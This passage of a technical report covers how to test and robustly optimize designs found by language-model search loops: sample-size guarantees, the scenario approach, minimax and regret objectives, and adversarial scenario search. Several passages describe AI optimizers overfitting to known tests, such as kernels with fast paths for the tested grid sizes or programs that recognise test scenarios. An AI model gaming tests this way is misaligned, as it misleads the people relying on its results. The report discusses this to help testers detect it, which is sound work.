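Testing a thousand times as many candidates requires only 3.3 times as many scenarios, but the tester must fix the candidates in advance, which is impossible in an AI loop that reuses its scenarios. In the extreme case, the optimizer could write a program that recognizes the 496 test scenarios, handles each correctly and fails everywhere else, so it would pass despite a failure rate close to 100%. Adaptive search needs Gallego's guarantee, which accounts for the amount of feedback.

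Drawing new scenarios for each design makes the simple formula valid again, because the design is fixed before its scenarios are drawn. But testing 1,000 proposals in 496 new scenarios each takes 496,000 runs. Searching with a smaller test and then checking ten finalists in 265 fresh scenarios takes far fewer, since the final check adds only 2,650 runs.

If no finalist passes and the search resumes, the next check needs new scenarios and a smaller β, since every attempt is another chance for a bad design to pass by luck. With five planned attempts at one design each, about 230 scenarios per attempt keep the total risk of passing a bad design at 5%. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* analyses a similar procedure that alternates between designing on one set of scenarios and testing on another. It derives the expected number of repetitions, so users can weigh extra design scenarios against extra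 attempts.

### The scenario approach

Under some conditions, the scenarios used to choose a design can also provide the guarantee, without a separate check. In Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach, the designer draws N random scenarios and finds the cheapest design that meets a requirement in all of them. The guarantee applies if the problem is convex, which means, among other things, that any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. For example, if two sets of beam thicknesses both satisfy a linear limit on weight, any weighted average of them does too.

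The proof starts with N + 1 random scenarios, leaves out each one in turn, and finds the best design for the remaining N. In a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, at most d scenarios are decisive, meaning that the best design improves without them. Leaving out any other scenario does not change the design, so it still meets the requirement in the omitted scenario. The design can therefore fail in the omitted scenario in at most d of the N + 1 cases. Since an omitted scenario is as random as any new one, the average failure rate is at most d/(N + 1).

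From this average, Calafiore and Campi derive that N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 scenarios are enough to keep the failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − β. For ten adjustable numbers, a 5% failure rate and β = 0.00001, that is almost 20 million scenarios. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, reduced this to 581. They proved that the probability of a failure rate above ε is at most

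Σ C(N,i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. For some convex problems the probability equals this sum, so no general formula can do better.

With d = 1, the sum is (1 − ε)^N, the same as for checking a finished design on fresh scenarios. A design with more adjustable numbers can fit the sampled scenarios more closely, so N has to grow. For a 2% failure rate at 95% confidence, ten adjustable numbers need about 780 scenarios, compared with 149 for checking a finished design. N does not depend on the number of uncertain conditions, whereas a grid with five values for each of ten conditions would have almost ten million points.

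This guarantee does not carry over directly to program search because a program has no small, fixed number of adjustable parameters to limit how many scenarios can be decisive. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) shows a non-convex problem with six constraints in which removing any one changes the best design. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number of decisive scenarios has no upper limit. The same could happen with an optimizer that adds a branch for each scenario in which its program failed.

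Campi and colleagues therefore count the decisive scenarios after the design is finished. More precisely, they look for a small subset of scenarios from which the same procedure would produce the same design. If this subset has k members, the failure rate is at most

ε(k) = 1 − ( β / (N · C(N,k)) )^(1/(N−k)),

with confidence 1 − β. With 1,000 scenarios and β = 0.000001, the limit is 5.4% for a subset of six and 7.7% for a subset of eleven. If every scenario is necessary, the limit is 100%. The result also covers heuristic procedures that do not find the best design, as long as the finished design meets the requirement in all N scenarios.

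In principle this could include an AI optimizer, but the standard method of finding the subset leaves out one scenario at a time and repeats the procedure, so 1,000 scenarios would require 1,000 more searches. The procedure also has to return the same design whenever it receives the same scenarios. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester would have to make those random choices the same in every run.

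Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, proved a much tighter limit on the failure rate under stricter conditions. The order of the scenarios must not matter, and adding scenarios must change the design if and only if the design fails in at least one of them. In 500 simulated non-convex problems with 400 scenarios each, every failure rate was below the limit. AI loops usually violate these conditions because even a scenario that the final program handles well changes the scores during the search, which changes the later prompts and programs.

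The convex guarantee can still be useful for the last step of a search. A language model could write the structure of a controller, leaving ten numbers to set. If the structure is final before anyone draws the scenarios, and choosing the numbers is a convex problem, the formula applies with d = 10. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this step that solves three classes of convex problems and calculates the limit on the failure rate.

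### Rules for held-out tests

The sample-size formulas assume that the optimizer has no information about the particular held-out scenarios. Gallego's rules are meant to ensure this. Testers should check the task description for leaks like the one in the cryptographic tasks and avoid values that a model can guess, such as the standard moduli in lattice cryptography.

Held-out sizes are harder to guess if they do not follow the usual pattern. GPT-5.5's kernels for magnetic spins and fluid simulation had fast paths for the tested grid sizes, which were powers of two. Neither kernel could use its fast path on the held-out grids, whose sides of 1,536 and 192 are not powers of two. The spin kernel's speedup fell from 1.09 to 0.88 and the fluid kernel's from 1.33 to 1.01. A held-out grid of 512 might not have revealed the problem if GPT-5.5 had also written a branch for that size. Changing the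 distribution of the data, as in the bucket-scatter test, makes guessing even harder.

A held-out test should measure performance as well as correctness. Gallego classified nine kernels as tuned to the tested configurations. All nine gave correct results in the held-out configuration, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone, but eight were slower than the kernels they replaced.

Before running any held-out tests, Gallego also recommends searching the code for branches that check configuration values. This search takes almost no computing and would have flagged every kernel with an explicit branch. It would not have found the subroutine that overflowed the registers or the constant that was off by 5.

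These rules make each held-out scenario more informative, but testers still need many of them. After a single pass, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%. A test at an unusual size is also a poor guide to typical performance if nearly all users run powers of two. A tester can use a few awkward scenarios to detect shortcuts and a larger random sample to estimate how often users will have trouble.

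Waiting until the end to test for overfitting can waste most of a search. Aït Aoudia and colleagues suggest, but did not test, running a separate validation tool during the search only to detect programs that have begun to overfit, so that the loop stops refining them. Even if the language model never sees the validation results, they affect which programs become parents, so some information about the validation scenarios still leaks into the search. With a fixed validation set, the tool would have had to check all 1,890 working programs from the six-path receiver search on the same scenarios. Drawing new validation scenarios for each generation would reduce the leak, but the final check would still need scenarios that the loop had never used.

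In their other task, Aït Aoudia and colleagues did run a final check under new conditions. The optimizer developed a receiver on one standard model of how radio signals spread, and the researchers tested it on two others. On both, it carried about as much data as a neural-network receiver. But all three models used the same nominal delay spread and user speeds of 0 to 3 metres per second, so the check does not show how well the receiver would work in a moving car.

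### What the chosen distribution leaves out

Calafiore and Campi point out that the probability distribution in their method both generates the scenarios and defines the failure rate that the guarantee limits. A test that never draws scenario 4 can therefore certify design S as having no failures, however large the sample.

Errors in the scenario frequencies can also make the failure rate higher in use than in the test. If some scenarios are up to ten times more common in use, an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate in the test becomes 20% in use. Design S would reach 20% if scenario 4 rose from 2% to 20% of use.

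A low failure rate may not be enough, even when scenarios are sampled from the right distribution. Calafiore and Campi describe a minimization problem in which one condition in a million makes a requirement extremely hard to meet. The objective value is 1,000,000 for a design that always meets the requirement, but 0 for one that may fail slightly more than once in a million cases. A sample of 3,000 scenarios would miss the difficult condition 99.7% of the time, and the optimizer would then choose the second design. That choice is reasonable if a failure only slows down a web page, but not if it crashes an aircraft.

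## Worst-case objectives and uncertainty sets

A designer may not know how often each scenario occurs, or may not be able to accept even rare failures. In either case, the designer can choose a set U of scenarios, called the uncertainty set, and score each design by its worst result in that set:

J(x) = max c(x,s), over all scenarios s in U.

This is called a minimax objective because the optimizer looks for the design x with the smallest maximum of c(x,s) over all scenarios s in U. Equivalently, it looks for the smallest number t such that some design x has c(x,s) ≤ t for every s in U. For the solution, c(x,s) is therefore guaranteed not to exceed t in any scenario in U.

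In the running example, the highest costs are 80 for S, 30 for M and 17 for R, so the worst-case objective selects R. It would still select R if scenario 4 occurred only once in a million requests, because the score doesn't depend on how often each scenario occurs. The price of robustness, the performance given up in the nominal scenarios, is 5 in scenario 1 compared with S. R also has the worst true average cost of the three.

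### How a robust constraint becomes an ordinary one

If U contains infinitely many scenarios, nobody can test them all. For linear constraints, a formula can replace the testing. Suppose a design consists of numbers x₁, …, xₙ that must satisfy

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

and the designer knows the coefficients only roughly. The true value of each is āⱼ + δⱼzⱼ, where āⱼ is the estimate, δⱼ is the largest plausible error and zⱼ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. A scenario is one choice of all the zⱼ.

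The most that error j can add to the left-hand side is rⱼ = δⱼ|xⱼ|, which happens when zⱼ is 1 or −1, with the same sign as xⱼ. The constraint therefore holds in every scenario if and only if

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ b.

To remove the absolute values, the designer replaces |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and adds the constraints −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ. If the original problem was a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), the new one is too, and ordinary software can solve it.

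This uncertainty set is a box, in which every coefficient can take its worst value at the same time. This is extremely unlikely when there are many independent errors, and smaller sets require smaller safety margins.

| Uncertainty set | Limit on the errors | Safety margin | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Each zⱼ is between −1 and 1 | r₁ + … + rₙ | Linear |
| Ellipsoid | z₁² + … + zₙ² ≤ Ω² | Ω · √(r₁² + … + rₙ²) | Conic quadratic |
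| Budgeted | As for the box, and the sizes of the zⱼ add up to at most Γ | Sum of the Γ largest rⱼ | Linear |

With 100 uncertain coefficients and every rⱼ equal to 1, the box requires a margin of 100. An ellipsoid with Ω = 3 and a budgeted set with Γ = 30 both require 30. An ellipsoid is a poor choice when few coefficients are uncertain, because part of it can lie outside the box. With four such coefficients and Ω = 3, it requires a margin of 6, although their errors can add at most 4.

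Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the budgeted set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The budget Γ can be anything from 0, which gives the nominal problem, to n, which gives the box. For a whole number Γ, the constraint is certain to hold as long as no more than Γ coefficients differ from their estimates. To keep the problem linear, Bertsimas and Sim write the sum of the Γ largest rⱼ as the smallest possible value of

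Γp + q₁ + … + qₙ, where p + qⱼ ≥ rⱼ and no variable is negative.

For example, if the rⱼ are 5, 3, 2 and 1 and Γ = 2, the smallest value comes from p = 3 and q₁ = 2, with the other qⱼ equal to zero. That value is 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, which is 5 + 3. The solver can choose p and the qⱼ along with the design.

If more than Γ coefficients are wrong, the constraint will probably still hold. When the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of a violation is at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)) for the budget and e^(−Ω²/2) for the ellipsoid. Both bounds are 1.1% in the example with 100 coefficients. To keep the same guarantee, Γ only needs to grow with the square root of n, so 10,000 coefficients would need a budget of 300.

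Bertsimas and Sim's example is a knapsack problem with 200 items, a weight limit of 4,000 and weights that can be wrong by up to 10%. Without protection, the best selection is worth 5,592. Full protection with the box reduces this value by 5.5%, to 5,283. A budget of 36.8 reduces it by only 1.54%, and by a tighter version of the probability bound, the selection will exceed the weight limit at most 0.57% of the time.

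The loss in performance is small only if the errors are independent. If someone weighed all the items on the same faulty scale, every recorded weight could be 10% too low at once. The probability guarantee would then no longer hold, and the box would be the right uncertainty set.

### Small errors that break optimal solutions

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured how well ordinary optimal solutions to 90 linear programs withstand errors in the data. The programs came from NETLIB, a standard collection of test problems, mostly from real applications. They treated simple coefficients such as 1 as exact and ones such as 15.79081 as uncertain, because numbers like the latter usually describe a physical process that nobody can measure so exactly.

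With errors of only 0.01% in the uncertain coefficients, the optimal solutions to 13 of the 90 problems violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side, and in six of those problems a violation exceeded 100%. Roos and den Hertog (2017) report in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* that 27 problems had severe violations at an error level of 1%.

One constraint in a problem called PILOT4 shows how such small errors can matter so much. At the optimal solution, its left-hand side is one term of about 104,958 minus several others that add up to about 104,935. The difference must be at least 23.4, and the solution meets this minimum exactly because leaving a margin would not have improved the objective. Errors of 0.1% in the coefficients of the subtracted terms can change their total by up to 105, about 4.5 times the required difference. In a simulation with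 random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and 18% of the time it fell short by more than 150% of the required value.

Protecting against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective surprisingly little, by less than 1% in every problem. Apparently these problems have many nearly optimal solutions, some of which tolerate errors better. Protecting against larger errors worsened the objective more. Roos and den Hertog report that some solutions protected against 1% errors had objectives up to 10% worse.

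Robust solutions can also protect a physical design against manufacturing errors. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) designed an antenna from 40 concentric rings by choosing how strongly to amplify each ring's signal. The antenna's response had to be between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible in the others. The table shows the strongest unwanted response when each amplification is slightly wrong. The ranges come from 100 random trials, and the two robust designs were designed for errors of up to 0.1%.

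| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The nominal design is useless in practice because nobody can build an amplifier without error. Assuming no error, the ellipsoid design has 3.6 times the nominal design's unwanted response, but this is still weak compared with the response in the wanted directions.

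In the same paper, robustness reduced performance even less for a framework of elastic bars. The nominal design was the stiffest possible under its main load, but an unexpected load one hundredth as large made it 17 times less stiff. A robust design was only 0.2% less stiff under the main load, and its stiffness hardly changed under small additional loads.

### Hard scenarios and poor designs

A high cost does not always mean that a design is poor. The scenario may simply be hard for every design. Regret separates the two by subtracting the lowest cost that any available design achieves in the same scenario:

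regret(x,s) = c(x,s) − min c(x′,s), over all designs x′.

Minimax regret selects the design whose largest regret is smallest. In the running example, the lowest costs in the four scenarios are 10, 13, 16 and 17. The largest regrets are 63 for S, 13 for M and 5 for R, so minimax regret also selects R. With a smaller uncertainty set, the two objectives can select different designs.

| Scenarios in U | Highest cost (S, M, R) | Choice | Largest regret (S, M, R) | Choice |
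|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16, 13, 15 | M | 3, 2, 5 | M |
| 1 to 3 | 30, 18, 16 | R | 14, 2, 5 | M |
| 1 to 4 | 80, 30, 17 | R | 63, 13, 5 | R |

Over scenarios 1 to 3, R has the lower maximum because it is better than M by 2 in scenario 3. Regret also includes the 5 by which R is worse than S in scenario 1, so M is better by that measure.

The difference matters more if U contains a scenario that no design handles well. Suppose scenario 5 is a network outage, in which S costs 100, M 104 and R 103. The worst-case objective now selects S because it costs slightly less in the outage, even though its cost in scenario 4 is nearly five times R's. The regrets in scenario 5 are 0 for S, 4 for M and 3 for R, so minimax regret still selects R.

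If the outage cost exactly 100 with every design, all three would have the same worst-case score, and the optimizer could not rank them. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes this problem in training AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. An adversary that picks scenarios to minimize the agents' score can keep picking impossible ones, from which the agents learn nothing. Impossible scenarios have zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by picking them.

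Noise can distort a worst-case objective. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs an example with two data sources, one without noise and one so noisy that every model has a large error on it. Minimizing the worst error favours the noisy source and leads to a largest regret of 0.21, while minimizing the largest regret reduces it to 0.03. The model that minimizes the worst error may still do better on one of the sources.

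Regret is harder to calculate because it requires the best achievable performance in every scenario. Nobody knows that value for a program or a wing, and estimating it may take a separate search for each scenario. If a search stops too early, the regret for that scenario will look too small.

A design that nobody would use can also change the regrets of the other designs. Suppose the optimizer finds a program with a cost of 1 in scenario 1 and 90 in the other three. The lowest cost in scenario 1 drops from 10 to 1, and the largest regrets become 63 for S, 13 for M and 14 for R. M now ranks ahead of R, although neither has changed. An AI optimizer could easily produce such a program by exploiting a fault in one scenario's test, so someone should check the designs that set the lowest costs.

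### When the worst case is a poor guide

Even without outages, a worst-case score can depend on a single strange scenario, which makes it a poor guide during a search. If a new version of R cut the cost in scenario 1 from 15 to 10 but still cost 17 in scenario 4, its score would not improve, and a loop that keeps only higher-scoring designs would reject it. Breaking ties by average cost would fix this. Noise also tends to inflate the highest of many measured costs, just as it inflates the best of many scores, so the tester should rerun the worst few scenarios.

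The designer chooses U by judgement, and the result can depend heavily on that choice, as the table for the running example shows. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski consider it an advantage that a designer can easily enlarge U. They compare this to engineers making the bars of a railway bridge 30% to 50% thicker than calculated to allow for rare conditions and errors in the model. But if U is too large, the robust design may be much too expensive, or there may be no design that satisfies every constraint.

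Applying each constraint separately can also make a solution overcautious. *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) gives an example that can be read as two warehouses sharing a total demand of one unit, with an unknown split. Either warehouse might receive the whole demand, so a robust plan stocks one unit in each, which is twice the total demand. The extra stock is reasonable if any shortage would be a disaster and stock cannot be moved between warehouses, but it is wasteful if small shortages are acceptable.

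Roos and den Hertog limit the expected total violation across all constraints, taking the worst case over a set of probability distributions. In some NETLIB problems, full protection against 1% errors made the objective more than 4% worse. Their method removed more than half of the violation and made the objective only 0.1% worse.

In another method, called light robustness, the designer decides how much nominal performance to give up and then minimizes constraint violations within that limit. The same kind of limit can be used with a worst-case score. If the cost in scenario 1 may rise by at most 2, R is ruled out, and M is chosen because its highest cost is 30, compared with 80 for S. The limit may be easier to agree on than the size of U, because users can usually say how much slowdown they would accept.

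### Protection at the edge of the set

The minimax guarantee does not cover scenarios outside the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues state, as an assumption of the method, that the designer is responsible for the consequences only when the data lie within U.

Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that optimization can make a system robust to the conditions it was designed for and extremely sensitive to others. They illustrate this with a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each cell is empty or holds one tree. A spark lands on a random cell, and if that cell holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. The score is the average share of cells that still hold trees after the spark.

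In a forest planted at random, adding more trees eventually lowers the score, because most of the trees become connected and burn together. An optimizer given the probability of a spark at each location can score much higher by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. One method adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected score most, and reaches scores above 0.9. The firebreaks enclose small areas where sparks are common and large areas where they are rare.

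This saves many trees as long as the sparks follow the expected pattern. If sparks become equally likely everywhere, they often land in the large areas, and large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree planted by mistake in a firebreak can also let the fire through. A randomly planted forest has no such weak points, but scores much lower to begin with.

The forest optimizer maximizes an average instead of minimizing the worst case, so the model does not test minimax designs directly. Carlson and Doyle also stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system, and their comparisons with power grids and computer networks are only analogies. But a minimax objective likewise does not reward protection against scenarios outside U.

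The loss of protection outside the set is not always sudden. The robust antennas were built for errors of up to 0.1% but still worked almost as well with errors of 2%. Designers can also ask for a gradual loss explicitly, with an extension called the globalized robust counterpart. For a worst-case cost, it requires

c(x,s) ≤ t + α · dist(s,U) for every possible scenario s,

where dist(s,U) is the distance from s to the set and α is the permitted increase in cost per unit of distance. Inside U, the distance is zero and the usual limit applies. The designer still has to decide how to measure distance, which is easy for temperatures but not for different kinds of software workload.

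Carlson and Doyle suggest the simpler precaution of accepting a score somewhat below the maximum and using the slack to protect against other faults. In their model, this means planting fewer trees. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a response to their work, finds that forests designed to avoid total ruin are more robust than those with the highest average score, even when planted without mistakes.

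### Why programs and simulators need a search

The formulas for boxes, ellipsoids and budgeted sets work because the objective is linear in the uncertain numbers, which makes the worst scenario easy to calculate. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note, however, that with quadratic constraints even a box can make the robust problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Approximations exist for some of these problems, but they also require knowing the mathematical form of the constraints.

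A program's running time or a simulated wing's drag usually has no such formula. The score function can run the design in a scenario and return a score, but it cannot calculate which scenario would be the worst. Testing only the extremes is enough for a linear constraint, where a design that works at every corner of a box also works everywhere inside it, but it is not enough for these scores. The Daedalus airfoils did badly between the lift coefficients that Drela's optimizer had tested, and a program can contain a fault that appears at only one input size.

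If U is a short list of scenarios, the score function can run all of them and return the highest cost. For a larger set, it has to search for bad scenarios, possibly with the help of another AI system. The highest cost found is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a search that finds no cost above 30 for design S does not rule out a scenario in which S has a cost of 80.

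## Searching for failing scenarios during optimization

When the worst scenarios are unknown and no formula can produce them, an optimizer can look for them while it designs. The usual method has an outer loop that improves designs on a set A of test scenarios and an inner loop that searches for scenarios in which the best design so far fails.

1. A starts out as the set of nominal scenarios.
2. The outer loop runs for a few rounds and returns the design x with the best score on A.
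3. The inner loop searches the uncertainty set U for the scenario s with the highest cost c(x,s).
4. This scenario joins A, the surviving designs get new scores, and the outer loop resumes.

The process ends when the inner loop finds nothing worse than what A already contains, or when the budget runs out.

In the running example, suppose A contains only scenario 1 and the score is the highest cost in A. Design S has the lowest score, 10. The inner loop then finds scenario 4, where S has a cost of 80. With both scenarios in A, S scores 80, M 30 and R 17, so R is now the best design. R's highest cost is also in scenario 4, which is already in A, so the inner loop adds nothing and the optimizer has found the minimax design with only two scenarios in A. But if the inner loop had found nothing worse than scenario 2, the optimizer would have chosen M.

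### Sorting networks and parasites

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used this idea to look for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The shortest known network for 16 numbers had 65 steps in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

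Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 networks and scored each by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly. After a few generations, almost all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. The population also tended to get stuck on a few imperfect solutions. The best network from these runs had 65 steps.

In the improved version, the tests, which Hillis called parasites, evolved too. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same grid position failed to sort. The best network from these runs had 61 steps, one more than the record.

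Tests that evolve help because random ones rarely expose a small flaw. A network that correctly sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen zeros and ones can sort any list of sixteen numbers. A network that fails on 66 of those sequences, about 0.1%, still passes 20 random tests 98% of the time. Parasites (the evolving sets of tests) that contain some of those 66 sequences score higher and spread. They gain more from a flaw that many networks share, which makes it harder for one imperfect network to take over the population.

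This paired evolution is called co-evolution. Hillis used it to find a better optimum. Robustness was not much of a concern, because anyone can test a finished 16-input network on all 65,536 sequences. A traffic router or a scheduler has no such complete test, so a flaw that the inner loop misses can remain in the final design.

### How old weaknesses come back

Co-evolution can cycle through the same failures if designs face only the newest test scenarios. Once an old scenario leaves the test set, designs lose their protection against it, and the inner loop has to find that scenario again.

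The running example cycles if the inner loop finds the scenario where the current design has the largest regret and replaces the previous scenario with it. S is best in scenario 1, but its regret is largest in scenario 4, where R is best. R's regret is largest in scenario 1, so the loop returns to S and alternates between S and R forever. If the loop keeps both scenarios, it selects R, which has the smallest maximum regret, and stops.

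*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps every earlier opponent. It uses a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the model evolves a program to beat all previous champions. Earlier research on self-play had found this approach to be more stable.

The programs from a single round, trained against one opponent, were brittle. Together they beat or tied with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28%. Programs from later rounds did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Opponents play the role of scenarios here, so this is fairly direct evidence that testing against a growing set of scenarios produces more general programs, although in this game failure comes from an active enemy.

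Keeping every scenario has drawbacks. Each design has to run in more and more of them, and if the score is an average, each new scenario changes it less than the one before.

Scenarios that made one program fail can also help test others. The tool from Zhou and colleagues stores workloads that exposed a weakness, along with near misses, and replays them on the next evolved program for the same task. In a test on the GPU placement task, replaying stored workloads found distinct weaknesses sooner than starting without them.

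### Robusta and network traffic

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) presents Robusta, a system that gives a language model inputs on which a heuristic fails, along with explanations of the failures. The researchers tested it on a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The heuristic sends small demands along their shortest paths and then calculates the best routes for the rest. It does badly when many small demands share a bottleneck with a few large ones, because the small demands take the capacity first.

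Robusta searches for such inputs with MetaOpt, an analyser that uses mathematical models of the heuristic and the optimal solution to look for inputs with the largest gap between the two. This gap, the suboptimality, is a form of regret. A second tool, XPlain, groups the failing inputs into regions and records where the heuristic's routes differ from the optimal ones.

For each region, one call to a language model describes the pattern behind the failures. Another call uses this description, the differences in routing and the heuristic's code to suggest improvements. A search modelled on FunSearch then writes a specialist heuristic for that region. In the region with the shared bottlenecks, the specialist reversed the original order and gave capacity to the largest demands first. An operator can choose a specialist based on the current traffic, or run all of them and use the best result.

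Karimi and colleagues also compared several kinds of prompt in a single step of the search, with ten attempts each. Carefully chosen inputs improved the worst case by at least 20%. Explanations also helped, but short suggestions helped more, probably because raw inputs and explanations make the prompt very long.

The full experiment used a network with 20 nodes and 30 links, along with five regions and 1,500 held-out inputs. Karimi and colleagues repeated it 20 times. The table gives the suboptimality as a percentage of the original heuristic's.

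| Method | Worst suboptimality | Average suboptimality | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 14% | 2.07% | 0.96 times the original |
| Robusta | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1.00 times the original |

Robusta's worst case was thus 28 times better than FunSearch's. However, MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each heuristic it analyses, and the language model could not reliably supply one for the programs it wrote. Karimi and colleagues therefore searched for failing inputs only once, for the starting heuristic, and reused them throughout, so the inner loop never searched for inputs on which the new heuristics fail. The 0.5% result shows that Robusta fixed the original heuristic's weaknesses almost completely, but the specialists may have new weaknesses on inputs that the original handled well.

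Part of the gain also disappeared on a larger network, which had 196 nodes and 486 links and was not used in the search. The analyser found a worst suboptimality of 46% for the original heuristic on this network. A heuristic that Robusta had designed on the smaller network reduced this to 27% without any changes. This left 59% of the original gap, compared with 0.5% on the small network.

MetaEase, introduced in *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization*, may make each new heuristic easier to analyse because it works directly from source code and needs no separate model of the heuristic. Speed remains a problem, since an optimizer may write thousands of candidates. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) reports that MetaOpt and MetaEase take minutes to hours even on small problems.

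A later system, *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026), lets the regions change as the heuristics improve. It divides the space of possible inputs into a grid by measurable features, such as how far apart the stops on a route are. Each cell stores a specialist heuristic, up to three inputs and notes on what works there. The system picks two heuristics from distant cells and evolves inputs that maximize the ratio of their costs, first in one direction and then in the other. An input on which both do equally badly has a ratio of 1, so the search does not favor it. A decision tree then predicts from the features which of the two will perform better, and this determines where each becomes the specialist.

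MOSAIC needs neither a mathematical model nor the optimal solution, so it can attack new heuristics as they appear. But when a cell has more than three inputs, MOSAIC keeps the ones on which the cell's specialist does best, so the grid is better at showing where each heuristic is strong than at recording its worst failures.

### RAISE and the limits of the search

An unrestricted inner loop may find scenarios that would never occur in practice. Some systems, including *ACEvo* (2025), have language models write both the heuristics and the hard scenarios. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) object in *RAISE* that this gives users little control over how far the scenarios stray from realistic conditions. Their system searches only near the training scenarios.

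In this report's notation, its objective is to find the design x with the lowest value of

max c(x,s), over all s in B(ε).

The uncertainty set B(ε), called an ε-ball, contains every scenario s that is within a distance ε of at least one training scenario sᵢ. Each scenario is a list of n numbers, and the distance is the average absolute difference between them:

d(s,sᵢ) = (1/n) · Σ |sⱼ − sᵢⱼ|, summed over j = 1, …, n.

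In bin packing, the numbers describe the distribution of item sizes. If each number is the share of items with a given size from 1 to 200, an ε of 0.002 lets the search change the sizes of up to 20% of the items, and an ε of 0.010 lets it change all of them.

#### The inner search

Every five generations, RAISE runs a small evolutionary search for a distribution on which its best heuristic packs badly. This search does not use a language model. It represents each candidate distribution by 18 numbers between 0 and 1. Nine of them set the weights of nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two separate peaks. Eight adjust details of those shapes, and the last changes the number of items by up to 10%.

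The search adds the weighted shapes to the average training distribution. If the result p lies too far from the nearest training distribution b, RAISE pulls it back along a straight line to the edge of the ball:

p′ = b + (ε / d(p,b)) · (p − b).

For example, if the distance is 0.008 and ε is 0.002, p′ keeps a quarter of the change. RAISE then generates items from p′ and runs the heuristic on them. It starts with eight candidates, keeps the four that reduce the heuristic's performance most, and combines and mutates them, for four generations in all. RAISE adds the worst scenario to the test and rescores every heuristic in the population. Scores usually fall because the test is harder, so scores from before and after the addition cannot be compared.

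RAISE ranks heuristics by their average performance over the test set, not by the minimax formula. Liu, Figalli and colleagues found that with minimax, a single odd scenario could dominate the ranking and make the search unstable.

This makes the ranking depend on how many scenarios the test contains. Suppose a test in the running example has five scenarios with the same costs as scenario 1, and the inner loop adds scenario 4. The averages are 21.7 for S, 15.0 for M and 15.3 for R, so M ranks first. Scenario 4 is also M's worst scenario, and if the inner loop adds a second copy, the averages become 30.0, 17.1 and 15.6, and R ranks first. If the test had begun with 26 copies of scenario 1, S would still rank first after one copy of scenario 4 was added. The share of scenario 4 in the average depends on the size of the test and how often the inner loop has run, not on how often scenario 4 occurs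 in use.

#### Results under changed conditions

Liu, Figalli and colleagues trained on five bin-packing scenarios with Weibull-distributed item sizes and tested on five other distributions. The table shows waste, the percentage of bins used beyond the theoretical minimum, for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. EoH stands for Evolution of Heuristics, and EoH-S is a version that trains on 128 varied scenarios.

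| Method | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
| Best Fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH-S | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |

RAISE reduced average waste by almost two thirds compared with EoH and beat Best Fit. EoH-S achieved most of this improvement without an inner loop by training on more varied scenarios, coming within 0.16 points of RAISE. RAISE is more useful when a tester has only a few examples and does not know which other conditions to include.

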